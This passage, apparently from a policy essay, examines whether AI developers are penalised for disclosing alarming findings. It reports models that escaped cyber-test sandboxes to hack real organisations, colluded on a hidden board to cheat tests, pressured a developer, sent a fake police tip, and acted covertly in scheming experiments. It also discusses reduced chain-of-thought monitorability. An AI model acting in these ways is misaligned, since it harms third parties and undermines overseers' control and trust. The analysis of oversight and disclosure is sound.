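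By the same logic, a developer that reported an 84% blackmail rate would score the same as one that reported 0%. A company could therefore raise its grade by answering routine questions about data, but not by searching for strange behavior.

A developer's grade in the Future of Life Institute's index depends partly on how safely its models behave, which the section on current harms measures with benchmark results. Outsiders run many of those benchmarks, so a developer can't improve that part of its grade by keeping its own findings private. In the sections on risk assessment and information sharing, a panel of experts gives credit for testing thoroughly and publishing the results. The experts can lower a company's grade if it reports a danger and releases the model anyway, but the lower grade would be for the release rather than the report.

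Neither index obviously drives away a company's customers. They probably have the most effect on journalists, policymakers and the companies' own staff, who can cite a low grade without reading several hundred pages of system cards.

### Whether the backlash made others quieter

The lapses over Gemini and GPT-4.1 came too early to support Mollick and Goldman's prediction that other developers would hide results after Opus 4. If anything, they suggest that developers were already willing to skip reports when competition was intense.

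xAI released Grok 4 seven weeks after the backlash, which is consistent with the backlash having deterred it from publishing a model card at launch. But xAI had published no report for its previous model either, and it published a card for Grok 4 in August. It therefore disclosed more after the backlash, whereas deterrence would have led it to disclose less.

OpenAI is a better test because it had published system cards for years and had the most to lose from a story like Anthropic's. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research published experiments on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. OpenAI's o3 took covert actions, such as withholding information it had been told to share, in about 13% of test cases. Special training reduced the rate to 0.4%. OpenAI published these results less than four months after Anthropic's week of bad headlines, though having a remedy to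 announce made publishing easier.

The average score on the Stanford index fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but this is weak evidence that fear of bad press made companies disclose less. The researchers had made the questions harder and changed which companies they scored. Many of the points that companies lost were for details about data, and worries about blackmail headlines are unlikely to have made Meta less willing to describe its training data.

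The public record of 2025 gives the deterrence claim little support, but it can't refute the claim either, because successful deterrence would leave no public trace. If someone at Google decided in June 2025 to leave an embarrassing test out of a model card, people reading the card wouldn't know about the test.

### OpenAI's reports in 2026

By the time OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its safety reports contained findings that would have seemed extraordinary a year earlier. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reported two from the company's safety overview: Astra had reached the highest level on OpenAI's scale of cyber capability, and it was substantially harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI monitors models partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Astra solves problems in fewer written steps and has more control over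 what it writes, so OpenAI has less reasoning to read and can trust it less.

eWeek called the loss of monitorability one of Astra's most controversial characteristics, and its evidence was OpenAI's own disclosure. The same publication had put the blackmail in its headline about Opus 4. OpenAI was now in the position that Anthropic had occupied in 2025, supplying critics with their best material.

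In the overview, OpenAI also described Astra as significantly safer in higher-risk situations and claimed a "Pareto improvement", meaning that the model handled unsafe requests better without refusing more harmless ones. Readers can't check from the overview whether OpenAI chose comparisons that favored the model.

OpenAI also kept updating the full card after publishing it. According to the card's change log (OpenAI, 2026), on September 22 the company revised Astra's scores on a set of health questions because it had configured the test wrongly. The same day it added results from updated alignment tests and an appendix on two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. A week later it added an appendix on "dots", a line of always-on agents that run on Astra. This is a change in practice, since OpenAI declined to publish a separate card for GPT-4.1 in April 2025. The change may not be voluntary,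 because California's law on severe risks took effect in January 2026 and applies to OpenAI.

None of this proves that OpenAI became more candid. Candor is better measured by the share of its alarming findings that a company publishes, and outsiders can count only the published ones. If, to invent some numbers, OpenAI published four of its five alarming findings in 2025 and twelve of thirty in 2026, its disclosures would have tripled while the share it published fell from 80% to 40%. Astra is far more capable than GPT-4.1, so there are more ways its behavior could alarm testers.

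### The man who wrote the warnings

David Robinson led the team that wrote OpenAI's safety reports, so he was better placed than outsiders to know how much was missing. According to thezvi, he was also the lead author of the Astra card. He resigned at the start of October 2026 and explained why in *The Atlantic*. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* reports that he had spent three and a half years at the company and overseen safety reports for 12 frontier launches.

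Robinson told Ezra Klein of *The New York Times* that OpenAI kept publishing warnings about dangerous models while continuing to train and deploy them, according to Infobae's *OpenAI seguía entrenando modelos de IA peligrosos pese a sus propias advertencias* (2026). In his essay, he blamed a culture that rushes from one launch to the next. As far as he knew, he had never met a colleague there with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. In WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he said AI needs the redundancy of an airport, where a tired mechanic can tick the wrong box without causing a crash.

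That is a different charge from hiding results, and it is slight evidence that the reports were complete. If his employer had been cutting the worst findings, a man resigning in protest would have had good reason to say so. But confidentiality may limit what he can say, and he was responsible for the reports, so he is not a neutral judge of how complete they were.

OpenAI answered that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. According to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, the company also promised more work with external evaluators and more monitoring during training. Some employees sided with Robinson. thezvi quotes Joshua Achiam, who works there, as calling the criticism substantive and its core correct.

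Robinson's account suggests a reason why the backlash against Anthropic didn't stop OpenAI from publishing warnings. A company risks fairly little by publishing a warning that doesn't commit it to doing anything about the danger. Miles Brundage, who used to advise OpenAI on policy, made a related complaint about "iterative deployment", the company's practice of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards as problems appear. He didn't object to learning from real use, but he objected to releasing models with known flaws (which are largely what a system card lists) when this only speeds up their release.

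The warnings can still hurt OpenAI later, in court and elsewhere. Robinson's criticism was effective partly because OpenAI's own reports supported it. thezvi thought careful readers of the Astra card could already see that things were badly wrong.

Departures like his also affect how long a company can keep a finding secret. Infobae counts at least 14 senior people who left OpenAI during 2026, including leaders in safety and ethics, and Mint reports that the company dismissed three researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Each person who leaves knows something about what the company tested and published. Most will keep quiet, but a developer that hid a serious finding in 2026 had to rely on more former employees to do so than it would have in 2025.

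## How four developers disclosed unauthorized access by their models in 2026

The disputes of 2025 were about what models did inside tests. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google got out of their tests and into other organizations' computer systems. The companies had fairly similar problems within months of each other, and in at least three cases the same contractor had made the same mistake. But they told the public in different ways and at very different speeds. These cases therefore offer the closest available comparison for testing whether developers that disclose alarming findings are criticized more, though some of the incidents were much worse than others.

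The models were hacking because their testers had told them to. In a "capture-the-flag" exercise, a standard test of cyber skill, a model must break into a fictional organization's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Developers usually run these tests without the filters that stop customers from using a model for hacking, to learn what the model can do without them. Testing this way is safe only if the model can't reach real people's or organizations' computers.

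| Developer and target | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the public knew | Who published first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | July | Between July 16 and 21 | July 16 (the breach), July 21 (OpenAI's role) | The victim |
| Anthropic: three organizations | From April | July 24 | July 30 | Anthropic |
| Meta: one company | By late July | Probably late July | August 5 | Meta |
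| Anthropic: a fourth incident | January | August or early September | September 9 | Anthropic |
| Google: three companies | May | Late July | September 18 | The Wall Street Journal |
| Anthropic: government and other websites | Before late September | Late September | October 9 | Anthropic and the Philadelphia police, on the same day |

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, reported in *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) that an autonomous AI system had got into part of its infrastructure and reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company had reported the incident to law enforcement but didn't know whose model was responsible. It thought the attacker might have used a commercial model with its safeguards defeated, or an open model without safeguards.

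Four days later, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) called the breach one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack, but still did not identify the culprit. On July 21, OpenAI and Hugging Face confirmed in a joint statement that the attack had come from OpenAI's models during a test, according to Straight Arrow News' *Frontier AI models escaped testing safeguards as Trump weighs regulations*.

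OpenAI's case was only partly self-disclosure. The company identified itself, and without that admission people might have gone on blaming an unknown criminal. But the breach was already news, and Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events and an open police report. Under the break-even rule, a company does better to disclose than to stay silent when exposure is this likely, so even one with no interest in honesty would probably have come forward.

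OpenAI staff disclosed more embarrassing details on August 5 in a talk at Black Hat, a computer security conference in Las Vegas. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue*, a group of models had used a secret message board during May and June to swap ideas for cheating on their tests, and they eventually reached the internet. Staff noticed the escape and cleaned up the affected system, but the models escaped again two days later. Nobody at OpenAI realized this until Hugging Face announced that it had been hacked. OpenAI had therefore known about an earlier escape before the July attack, though outsiders had not.

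OpenAI was slower to disclose some other incidents. Its agents hijacked a German-language wiki and several other websites, and OpenAI chose not to disclose this until Reuters reported it in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. The Australian government learned only in September about a June incident involving the portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

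Infosecurity Magazine quotes OpenAI's defense that neither the company nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment that appears in training, testing or use. This defense has some merit, since many odd behaviors aren't security incidents in the ordinary sense. But a company doesn't need a new standard to know that the owner of a hijacked wiki would want to be told. On September 16 OpenAI published a reporting framework and the six previously undisclosed cases that the Czech business newspaper covered.

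### Anthropic's review and its additions

Anthropic began searching its own test records on July 23, two days after OpenAI's statement, and stopped all cyber evaluations the same day. By July 24 it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. It notified the affected organizations and the contractor, Irregular, on July 27, and published its findings on July 30. These dates come from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

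Claude was told in the test instructions that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from a real company and reached a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data. Claude Mythos 5 released malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems. A third, unreleased model broke into one company's application and stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

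Anthropic reached two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed the unauthorized access. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the company declined to identify them. Anthropic therefore had a fairly good chance of keeping the incidents secret, at least for a while, if the contractor's staff also kept quiet. Of all the disclosures in this group, this one owed the least to outside pressure. However, disclosing at that time took less courage because OpenAI had just received the first and worst headlines. Some security experts suggested to Straight Arrow News that OpenAI's publicity had given Anthropic an opening to talk about its own mistakes.

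On August 4 the UK government's AI Security Institute publicly reported another incident from its own testing of Mythos 5. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model created online profiles to pressure a software developer into approving malicious code, but he refused.

In August, while gathering material for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found records that its July search had missed. They contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic announced it on September 9. By then, the company had widened its search to about 481 million records, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. It also signed an agreement giving METR at least eight weeks of broad access to its records and employees.

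The fourth incident complicates judging a developer's candor by how quickly it discloses. It became public more than seven months after it happened, a longer gap than in Google's case, because Anthropic hadn't known about it. But Anthropic had the records all along and began searching them only because a competitor's incident had been exposed.

### How Anthropic described its incidents

In its July post, Anthropic praised OpenAI for publishing and then listed four ways in which Anthropic's incidents were different, all of them flattering to the company. It claimed, for example, that the incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (The harness is the software that surrounds a model during a test.) Anthropic also said that its newest model had stopped once it realized where it was.

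Anthropic revised this account after about a month. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, added two faults in the models themselves, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The September 9 assessment reported that Mythos 5 had seen plenty of evidence that it was on the real internet and had explained it away. When researchers re-ran parts of the incident with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

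Other reassurances from July also weakened. When Anthropic re-ran the newest model's incident from various points, the model usually kept attacking, so the assessment acknowledged that the model may have stopped by luck. A summary of the Opus 4.7 incident now mentioned that the model had deleted records, whereas the July post had described stolen credentials and access to data but no deletion.

Anthropic admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements, and blamed its wish to disclose quickly. This is partly fair, since six days is not long to work out why a model did something, and a company that waits for a full analysis will be accused of withholding the news. But Anthropic could have published the facts in July and left the interpretation for later. The error also favored Anthropic, though an honest early guess could have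 erred in either direction.

The version of the claim that Anthropic made to Congress drew the most criticism. Nathan Calvin, whose list of complaints thezvi reprinted, wrote that Anthropic had told Congress in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals", and had later walked this back. Calvin's list doesn't date the letter. If it was the reply Anthropic sent to members of the House on August 24, the company publicly named two alignment problems only a week later.

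The letter's wording is accurate if read very literally. The September assessment found no sign that Claude had pursued any goal beyond the exercise it was given, so there was no evidence of misaligned *goals*. But there was evidence of misaligned behavior, and a legislator unfamiliar with the distinction would have concluded that nothing was wrong with the model. According to thezvi's paraphrase, Dario Amodei agreed that the matter could have been handled better and took responsibility, but suggested that a company can't expect to avoid every mistake.

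Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, called the August 24 reply "insufficient" in a follow-up letter that his office (2026) released on September 2. Anthropic had not handed over the logs he asked for or fully answered most of his questions, including one about how often in the past year its internally deployed models had acted outside their authorized limits. A week later Anthropic published the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident and disclosed the fourth incident.

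Casar criticized Anthropic for what it left out, and Calvin criticized the spin it put on what it disclosed. Neither objected to the company disclosing the incidents. Anthropic could have avoided most of this criticism by being more candid. But in practice, disclosing an incident still exposes a company to such criticism, because the company then has to answer questions about it, and each answer can be wrong.

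### The October report

On October 9 Anthropic published another report, on incidents it had discovered in late September. According to Ghaffary's Bloomberg article, *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, Claude had exploited basic software flaws, submitted forms it should not have, and bypassed restrictions to reach certain public data. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic considered these cases less severe than the earlier ones and wrote that they had "minimal real-world impact".

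In one incident, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a tip about a homicide. "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area," it wrote, leaving the name and contact fields blank. The police announced this themselves on the morning of the report. Claude had also submitted 20 visa applications through a State Department website, according to The Insider's Russian-language article *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*. All were incomplete, and nobody processed them.

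The Insider's headline featured the fake witness in a murder case, which is much more newsworthy than a misconfigured test environment. Anthropic's assurance that the impact was minimal is probably right if impact means damage to computers. It is less convincing for the police tip, since detectives could have wasted time on a witness who didn't exist.

The government's description was also harsher than the company's, even though Anthropic had informed the White House and each agency concerned. In a public statement that day, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, which oversees AI development and safety, said that Anthropic had contacted it about the "unauthorised and fraudulent use of government and other systems" and that the activity had stopped.

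The administration also announced that AI companies must now notify affected parties and address security incidents involving their models. This requirement applies to Anthropic's competitors too, so part of the official response to Anthropic's report affected companies that hadn't reported anything.

### Meta and Google

Meta's incident was similar to Anthropic's but smaller. One of its models was supposed to break into a fictitious company but instead broke into a real one whose website used the same name. Meta said that Irregular had wrongly let the model reach the internet. Irregular says it notified all the relevant developers in late July, so Meta probably published within a week or two of finding out.

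Irregular alerted Google to a breach at about the same time, at the end of July. News' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026) summarizes the Wall Street Journal report that made the incident public. In May, a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a test by Irregular in which the internet connection was open by mistake. The fictional target again shared its name with a real company. Google said nothing publicly until the newspaper asked about the incident in the week of September 18.

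Google's "four-month delay" therefore had two parts. Google apparently didn't know about the incident for more than two months, and after learning of it took about seven weeks to disclose it. Only the second part involved a decision about disclosure. Anthropic disclosed its first three incidents six days after learning of them.

Google argued that the hacks didn't warrant public disclosure because they had caused no harm. It said the model stopped each time it recognized that a system was real, and compared the episode to a bug bounty program, in which companies pay outsiders who find flaws in their systems. "In this case, the model acted appropriately," said Heather Adkins, a Google vice president of security engineering. The Tribune's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms* reports that Google had told the three companies and federal authorities, though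 it wouldn't name the companies or the version of Gemini.

Telling the victims matters a great deal because they needed to change their passwords, and it separates Google's conduct from an ordinary cover-up. The bug bounty comparison is weaker, because companies with such programs invite strangers to test their security, and nothing suggests that these three had. Jack Cable, who runs the AI security startup Corridor, thought Google had missed the point, which to him was that models were going outside their bounds and carrying out real cyberattacks, whether or not a particular attack did damage.

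The evidence that Google's model behaved well also comes only from Google. Anthropic gave a similar account of its newest model in July, but its own researchers undermined that account six weeks later when they re-ran the incident. A developer that publishes little doesn't have to check whether its first explanation is correct. The Google incident may have been milder than Anthropic's, but part of the apparent difference could come from how thoroughly each company investigated.

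### Tone of the coverage

Nobody seems to have counted the articles about these incidents, so any estimate of how much coverage they received is an impression. The headlines are easier to compare.

| Developer | Headline | Outlet |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "Claude broke out of its cage" | Fortune |
| Anthropic | "Claude 'gained unauthorized access' to 'real-world systems' during testing" | CBS News |
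| Google | "hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry" | Android Authority |
| Google | "Google kept it quiet for months" | TechSpot |

The coverage of both companies had a similar range. The full headline of Fortune's *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) added that two of the three affected companies "didn't even notice". Anthropic had mentioned this as evidence that its own search was proactive, but in the headline it became another alarming detail. By Anthropic's account, Claude had not broken out of anything, because its test environment was not closed off. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) and CBS News' *Anthropic reveals Claude "gained unauthorized access" to "real-world systems" during testing* (2026) were drier. Both mentioned the testing in the headline, which most outlets had not done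 with the blackmail story.

*Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) treated Google most gently, saying that the details "point to human error", which was roughly the explanation Anthropic had to retract. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) focused on Google's concealment. Other outlets wrote that Google "confirms" its hacks, whereas Anthropic "reveals" or "discloses" its own, and a careful reader would gather from "confirms" that somebody else had found out first. This penalty for silence is mild, because a hurried reader would learn the same thing from either headline, that an AI had hacked three companies.

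Prompt disclosure didn't protect a company from suspicion about its motives either. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, called OpenAI's July statement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". He joked that if he had committed felony hacking, lawyers, not the marketing team, would have written his press release. Allred had made a similar criticism of Anthropic's blackmail test a year earlier.

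Critics of the security failures mostly treated OpenAI and Anthropic alike. Helen Toner, who left OpenAI's board in 2023 after trying to remove its chief executive, said both sets of incidents happened because the companies were moving too fast to do things well. The Philadelphia Inquirer's headline was about companies that had promised to build AI safely, and its article recalled what the two chief executives had told the Senate in 2023. Meta's incident, published the same week, got a couple of paragraphs. A reputation for caring about safety seems to have made the incidents more newsworthy and the coverage more critical, much as Google's earlier promises had made its late model card easier to criticize.

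### Letters, inquiries and what caused them

OpenAI faced the heaviest official response. In early August, 15 Republican state attorneys general told the company that it may have broken the law when its systems hacked other companies, and instructed it to keep its records. In September, Axios reported that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. The Medicare event led to a hearing in Australia.

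Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Delaware Democrat, wrote to both OpenAI and Anthropic in August. House Democrats also wrote to both companies, with 29 signing the letter to OpenAI and 22 the letter to Anthropic, according to Business Standard's *US House Democrats seek answers from OpenAI, Anthropic over rogue AI agents*. The lawmakers wanted hearings, and Casar wanted both chief executives to testify.

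OpenAI may have suffered more than the other developers partly because its victim spoke first, but its incident was also worse. Its models exploited a previously unknown flaw to get through a working barrier, while Anthropic's, Meta's and Google's found an open connection. OpenAI's models also worked together, escaped twice, and broke into a well-known company that had already called the police. Attorneys general would probably have written to OpenAI about the incident even if it had announced everything itself on the first morning.

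The Australian case is a little different because the government learned of the access to its own health portal three months later, so it had reason to object to the delay as well as the access. OpenAI might have avoided some of the trouble by telling the government promptly in June. How much is hard to say, since legislators would worry about access to a health portal however soon they heard of it.

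An official confirmed to Reuters on September 30 that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices in the US, was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so it can't be a punishment for that disclosure. It therefore doesn't show whether developers that disclose are criticized more, although the disclosures presumably gave the investigators more evidence.

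The link between disclosure and criticism is simpler for Anthropic. The August letter, published by Rep. Greg Casar's office, takes its account of the incidents from the company's own post, including the point in Anthropic's favor that the models had not used any previously unknown flaw. Two of the victims hadn't noticed and the third had not yet been reached, so without the post the lawmakers would have had nothing to write about in August. In that sense, every question they asked Anthropic about these three incidents resulted from its disclosure, even though they were upset about the hacking.

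The disclosures also led to more disclosures, the opposite of what Mollick and Goldman feared in 2025. Hugging Face's post led OpenAI to its own models, and OpenAI's statement prompted Anthropic's review. Irregular alerted other developers in late July, and Meta published soon afterwards. Fortune (2026) introduced Anthropic as the second major lab that month to admit to real-world hacks, and disclosing second was probably easier than disclosing first. Anthropic asked other developers to run similar reviews. Google learned of its incident at about the time that request appeared but chose to say nothing.

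### Google's delay against Anthropic's promptness

The Google and Anthropic incidents are unusually well suited to comparison. Both involved an open connection, Irregular and three real organizations, and each company discovered its incident in the last ten days of July. Meta is a useful third case because it had the same fault and published early.

| | Anthropic (first three incidents) | Meta | Google |
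|---|---|---|---|
| Organizations entered | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Time from learning to public account | 6 days | Probably a week or two | About 7 weeks |
| Harm acknowledged | Credentials and data taken, records deleted | None reported | None, according to Google |
| Addressee of the House Democrats' August letters | Yes | No | No |

In the public record up to October, Google's delayed disclosure drew less criticism than Anthropic's prompt disclosure. Congress was angriest in the first half of August. When Senator Bernie Sanders asked AI executives on August 10 to pause the development of new models, he addressed the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, but not Google. Google was the fourth company to confirm an incident. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* treated the news as an addition to "a recent string of breaches" and moved on to the debate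 about slowing AI development, which Amodei had started the week before.

Research on stealing thunder would predict the opposite if the two incidents were equally bad, because Anthropic disclosed its own and someone else exposed Google's. But the experiments hold the misdeed constant, and Anthropic's was worse, or at least Anthropic admitted to something worse. Some of the criticism of Anthropic also came from how it framed the incident and from its four rounds of publication between July and October, each of which gave reporters a new article to write, while the criticism of Google lasted one weekend.

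Meta's experience suggests that Google gained less from its silence than the comparison with Anthropic implies. Meta published during the uproar and received neither a letter from House Democrats nor much newspaper coverage. If Google had announced in early August that a contractor's mistake had let Gemini into three companies, and that the model had stopped and taken nothing, it might well have been treated like Meta. It would then have avoided the TechSpot headline and could have argued that Gemini behaved well without first having to explain its silence. This is a guess, because three victims are worse than one and Google is a bigger target than Meta for people worried about frontier AI. If the guess is right, the delay was a small mistake even in terms of Google's own interests.

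The Gemini incident was also unlikely to stay secret, because Irregular's staff, three victim companies and federal officials all knew about it before the newspaper did. Telling the victims was responsible, but it made the story more likely to come out than if Google had told nobody.

In October the White House announced that companies must notify the parties affected, which addresses the case of a less scrupulous developer. The requirement wouldn't have made Google tell the public anything, because Google says it had already told the three companies and the authorities.

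## Whether disclosure earns credibility with governments

Google told federal authorities but not the public about its May incident, while Anthropic told both. So a developer can be open with a government without publishing anything. If publishing bad news earns credibility, officials should be more willing to believe a company that has done so, both when it warns them and when it reassures them. In 2026 the US government acted on Anthropic's warnings but was much less willing to accept its reassurances.

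### How a record of candor could persuade officials

Regulators can check published evidence. If a developer reports that its safeguards stop almost every attempt at some kind of misuse, government testers can try that misuse themselves. Once several claims have held up, officials have reason to believe the next one, even if they have no time to test it.

How much a record is worth depends on how often the developer has missed real dangers and how often it has raised false alarms. Suppose officials think that one new model in five has a serious hidden danger, and that the developer either warns or reassures them before each release. With invented rates for three developers, Bayes' rule gives:

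| Developer | Warns when there is a danger | Warns when there is none | Chance of danger after a warning | Chance of danger after a reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 90% | 5% | 82% | 3% |
| Alarmist | 90% | 50% | 31% | 5% |
| Secretive | 30% | 5% | 60% | 16% |

Out of 100 models, for example, the accurate developer warns correctly about 18 and wrongly about 4, so 82% of its warnings are right.

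The secretive developer's warnings are still fairly believable, because it rarely raises a false alarm. But its reassurances are nearly worthless, since they lower the estimated chance of danger only from 20% to 16%. A candid developer is therefore much more credible than a secretive one when it reports good news. Officials learn to discount the warnings of an alarmist developer, which is what Anthropic's critics accuse it of being.

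### Testing agreements and California's law

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), agreed with Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models before release. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) mentions "nearly two years" of such work with US government partners. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests both companies' models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that before Fable 5's launch, the US government, the British institute and others spent thousands of hours in total trying to get past the model's safeguards.

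These agreements are weak evidence that publishing earns trust. OpenAI got its agreement at the same time as Anthropic, and both offered access, which a company can give while publishing very little. Developers can also pull back from the relationship, as Anthropic did when it declined to submit a model to the British institute.

California's law on severe AI risks, SB 53, is better evidence that publishing can influence policy. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and risk assessments. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already published both, so legislators could see that the requirement was workable. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025 partly because it would formalize what the company already did.

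Such a law helps a candid developer by making its rivals disclose too, which eases the collective action problem that Avin and colleagues described. But that benefit also gives critics a reason to suspect the developer's motives. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the expert report that preceded SB 53, has since agreed to join Anthropic as its first chief global affairs officer. His move won't reassure people who already think the company is too close to its regulators.

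### Officials who believed a warning

The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* reports that Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but considered it too good at finding security flaws to release generally. Senior officials took this seriously. A congressional letter published by Rep. Latta's office cites Reuters reports from that month that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell had warned bank chief executives about the model's risks, and that Japan had set up a financial task force. The letter also cites OpenAI's essay on cybersecurity, so legislators were using developers' publications as evidence.

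Officials who believe a warning about a product also have a reason to restrict it. The same letter cites a Wall Street Journal report that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give more organizations access to Mythos. The administration later became concerned about a South Korean telecommunications company that already had access, according to a press account republished by Rep. Liccardo's office.

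This is probably the best example of a disclosure persuading a government. The April warning may not have been the only thing that persuaded officials, because CAISI had access to the model and could form its own view. But bank executives and foreign governments didn't have that access, so they must have relied heavily on Anthropic's word.

### The charge of fear-mongering

David Sacks, then the White House's AI and crypto czar, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means bending rules to suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. Sacks was replying to an essay by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, about why he was afraid of the technology his company was building.

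Clark's essay cited the published system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reported more signs that the model could tell when testers were examining it. But Sacks was complaining about laws. He blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that hurt startups, about two weeks after California's governor signed SB 53. A company that published the same system card but lobbied against the bill would probably not have drawn this attack.

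The charge can still make disclosure less valuable, because it casts Anthropic as the alarmist in the table above. Officials who believe it will treat each new alarming finding as lobbying and give the company less credit for reporting it. *A warning from Amazon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Sacks has repeatedly clashed with Anthropic over this.

### The February order and the Pentagon's designation

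The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about how the military could use Claude. In a February 26, 2026 letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Rep. Whitesides objected to a reported ultimatum demanding "unrestricted" military use (Office of Rep. Whitesides, 2026). He wrote that the department had also threatened to cancel contracts, label the company a supply-chain risk and possibly invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry.

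Anthropic refused terms that would have allowed its models to be used for "all lawful purposes", citing autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its models, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk to national security. Anthropic is contesting the designation in court. Reuters, Fortune and Politico attribute the break to this refusal, and none mentions a system card or test result as a cause.

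So the events of February shouldn't be counted as punishment for candor, although people often cite them first as an example of the government's hostility to Anthropic. They do make everything that followed harder to interpret, because by June a large part of the administration already disliked the company.

### How the export restrictions came about

The June restrictions are the most likely case of a government using a developer's disclosure against it, because they covered the models that Anthropic had described as dangerous in the wrong hands. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company not to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a license, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

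Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was on general sale, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and is available only to trusted organizations. The dates come from Anthropic and from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2 | Trump signs an order creating a voluntary process for sharing new models with the government |
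| June 9 | Anthropic releases both models |
| June 11 | Amazon reports a way around Fable 5's safeguards to officials |
| June 12, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw the models |
| June 12, 5:21 p.m. | Lutnick's letter arrives, and users lose Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. |
| June 26 | Commerce lets selected US organizations use Mythos 5 |
| June 30 | Commerce lifts the restrictions |

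Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. At least five other companies called officials before the order. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it had no obvious motive to hurt the company, and Politico's source believed that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

An outsider's test triggered the order. Anthropic had written at launch that every known safeguard could be bypassed to some extent and that someone would probably find a broad bypass eventually. That candor didn't make officials any calmer when Amazon reported a narrow bypass.

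### Whether Commerce relied on Anthropic's own reports

Lutnick's letter only partly answers the question. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that he relied on the power to control emerging technologies essential to national security and the power to require a license when a product might reach foreign military intelligence. He warned that Chinese or Russian military intelligence might obtain the models, according to a Reuters report in iTnews, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Bloomberg reported in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) that he cited statutes but gave no reason the restrictions were necessary. Neither Reuters nor Mayer Brown mentions him citing test results from Anthropic or anyone else.

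Mayer Brown's lawyers thought that the models' "reported offensive capabilities" gave his finding a factual basis in the public record. Much of that record came from Anthropic, and this is the closest the legal analysis comes to supporting the strong version of the claim.

The day after the order, Sacks wrote that Anthropic "itself widely promoted the idea that Mythos was a cyberweapon", and argued that the company therefore had to patch any hole in the safeguards, however small. *Export Control for Fable and Mythos* (mjtsai, 2026), a blog that collected reactions, reprinted the post. His argument relied on the developer's own warning and sounded official, but Sacks had left the czar's job by then and hadn't signed the letter. The argument is also hard to reconcile with his earlier charge of fear-mongering, unless he was holding Anthropic to its words without believing them.

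Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, gave Congress a different account at a July hearing. He said the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". S&P Global (2026) reports that when members asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. He also acknowledged that no interagency review had taken place.

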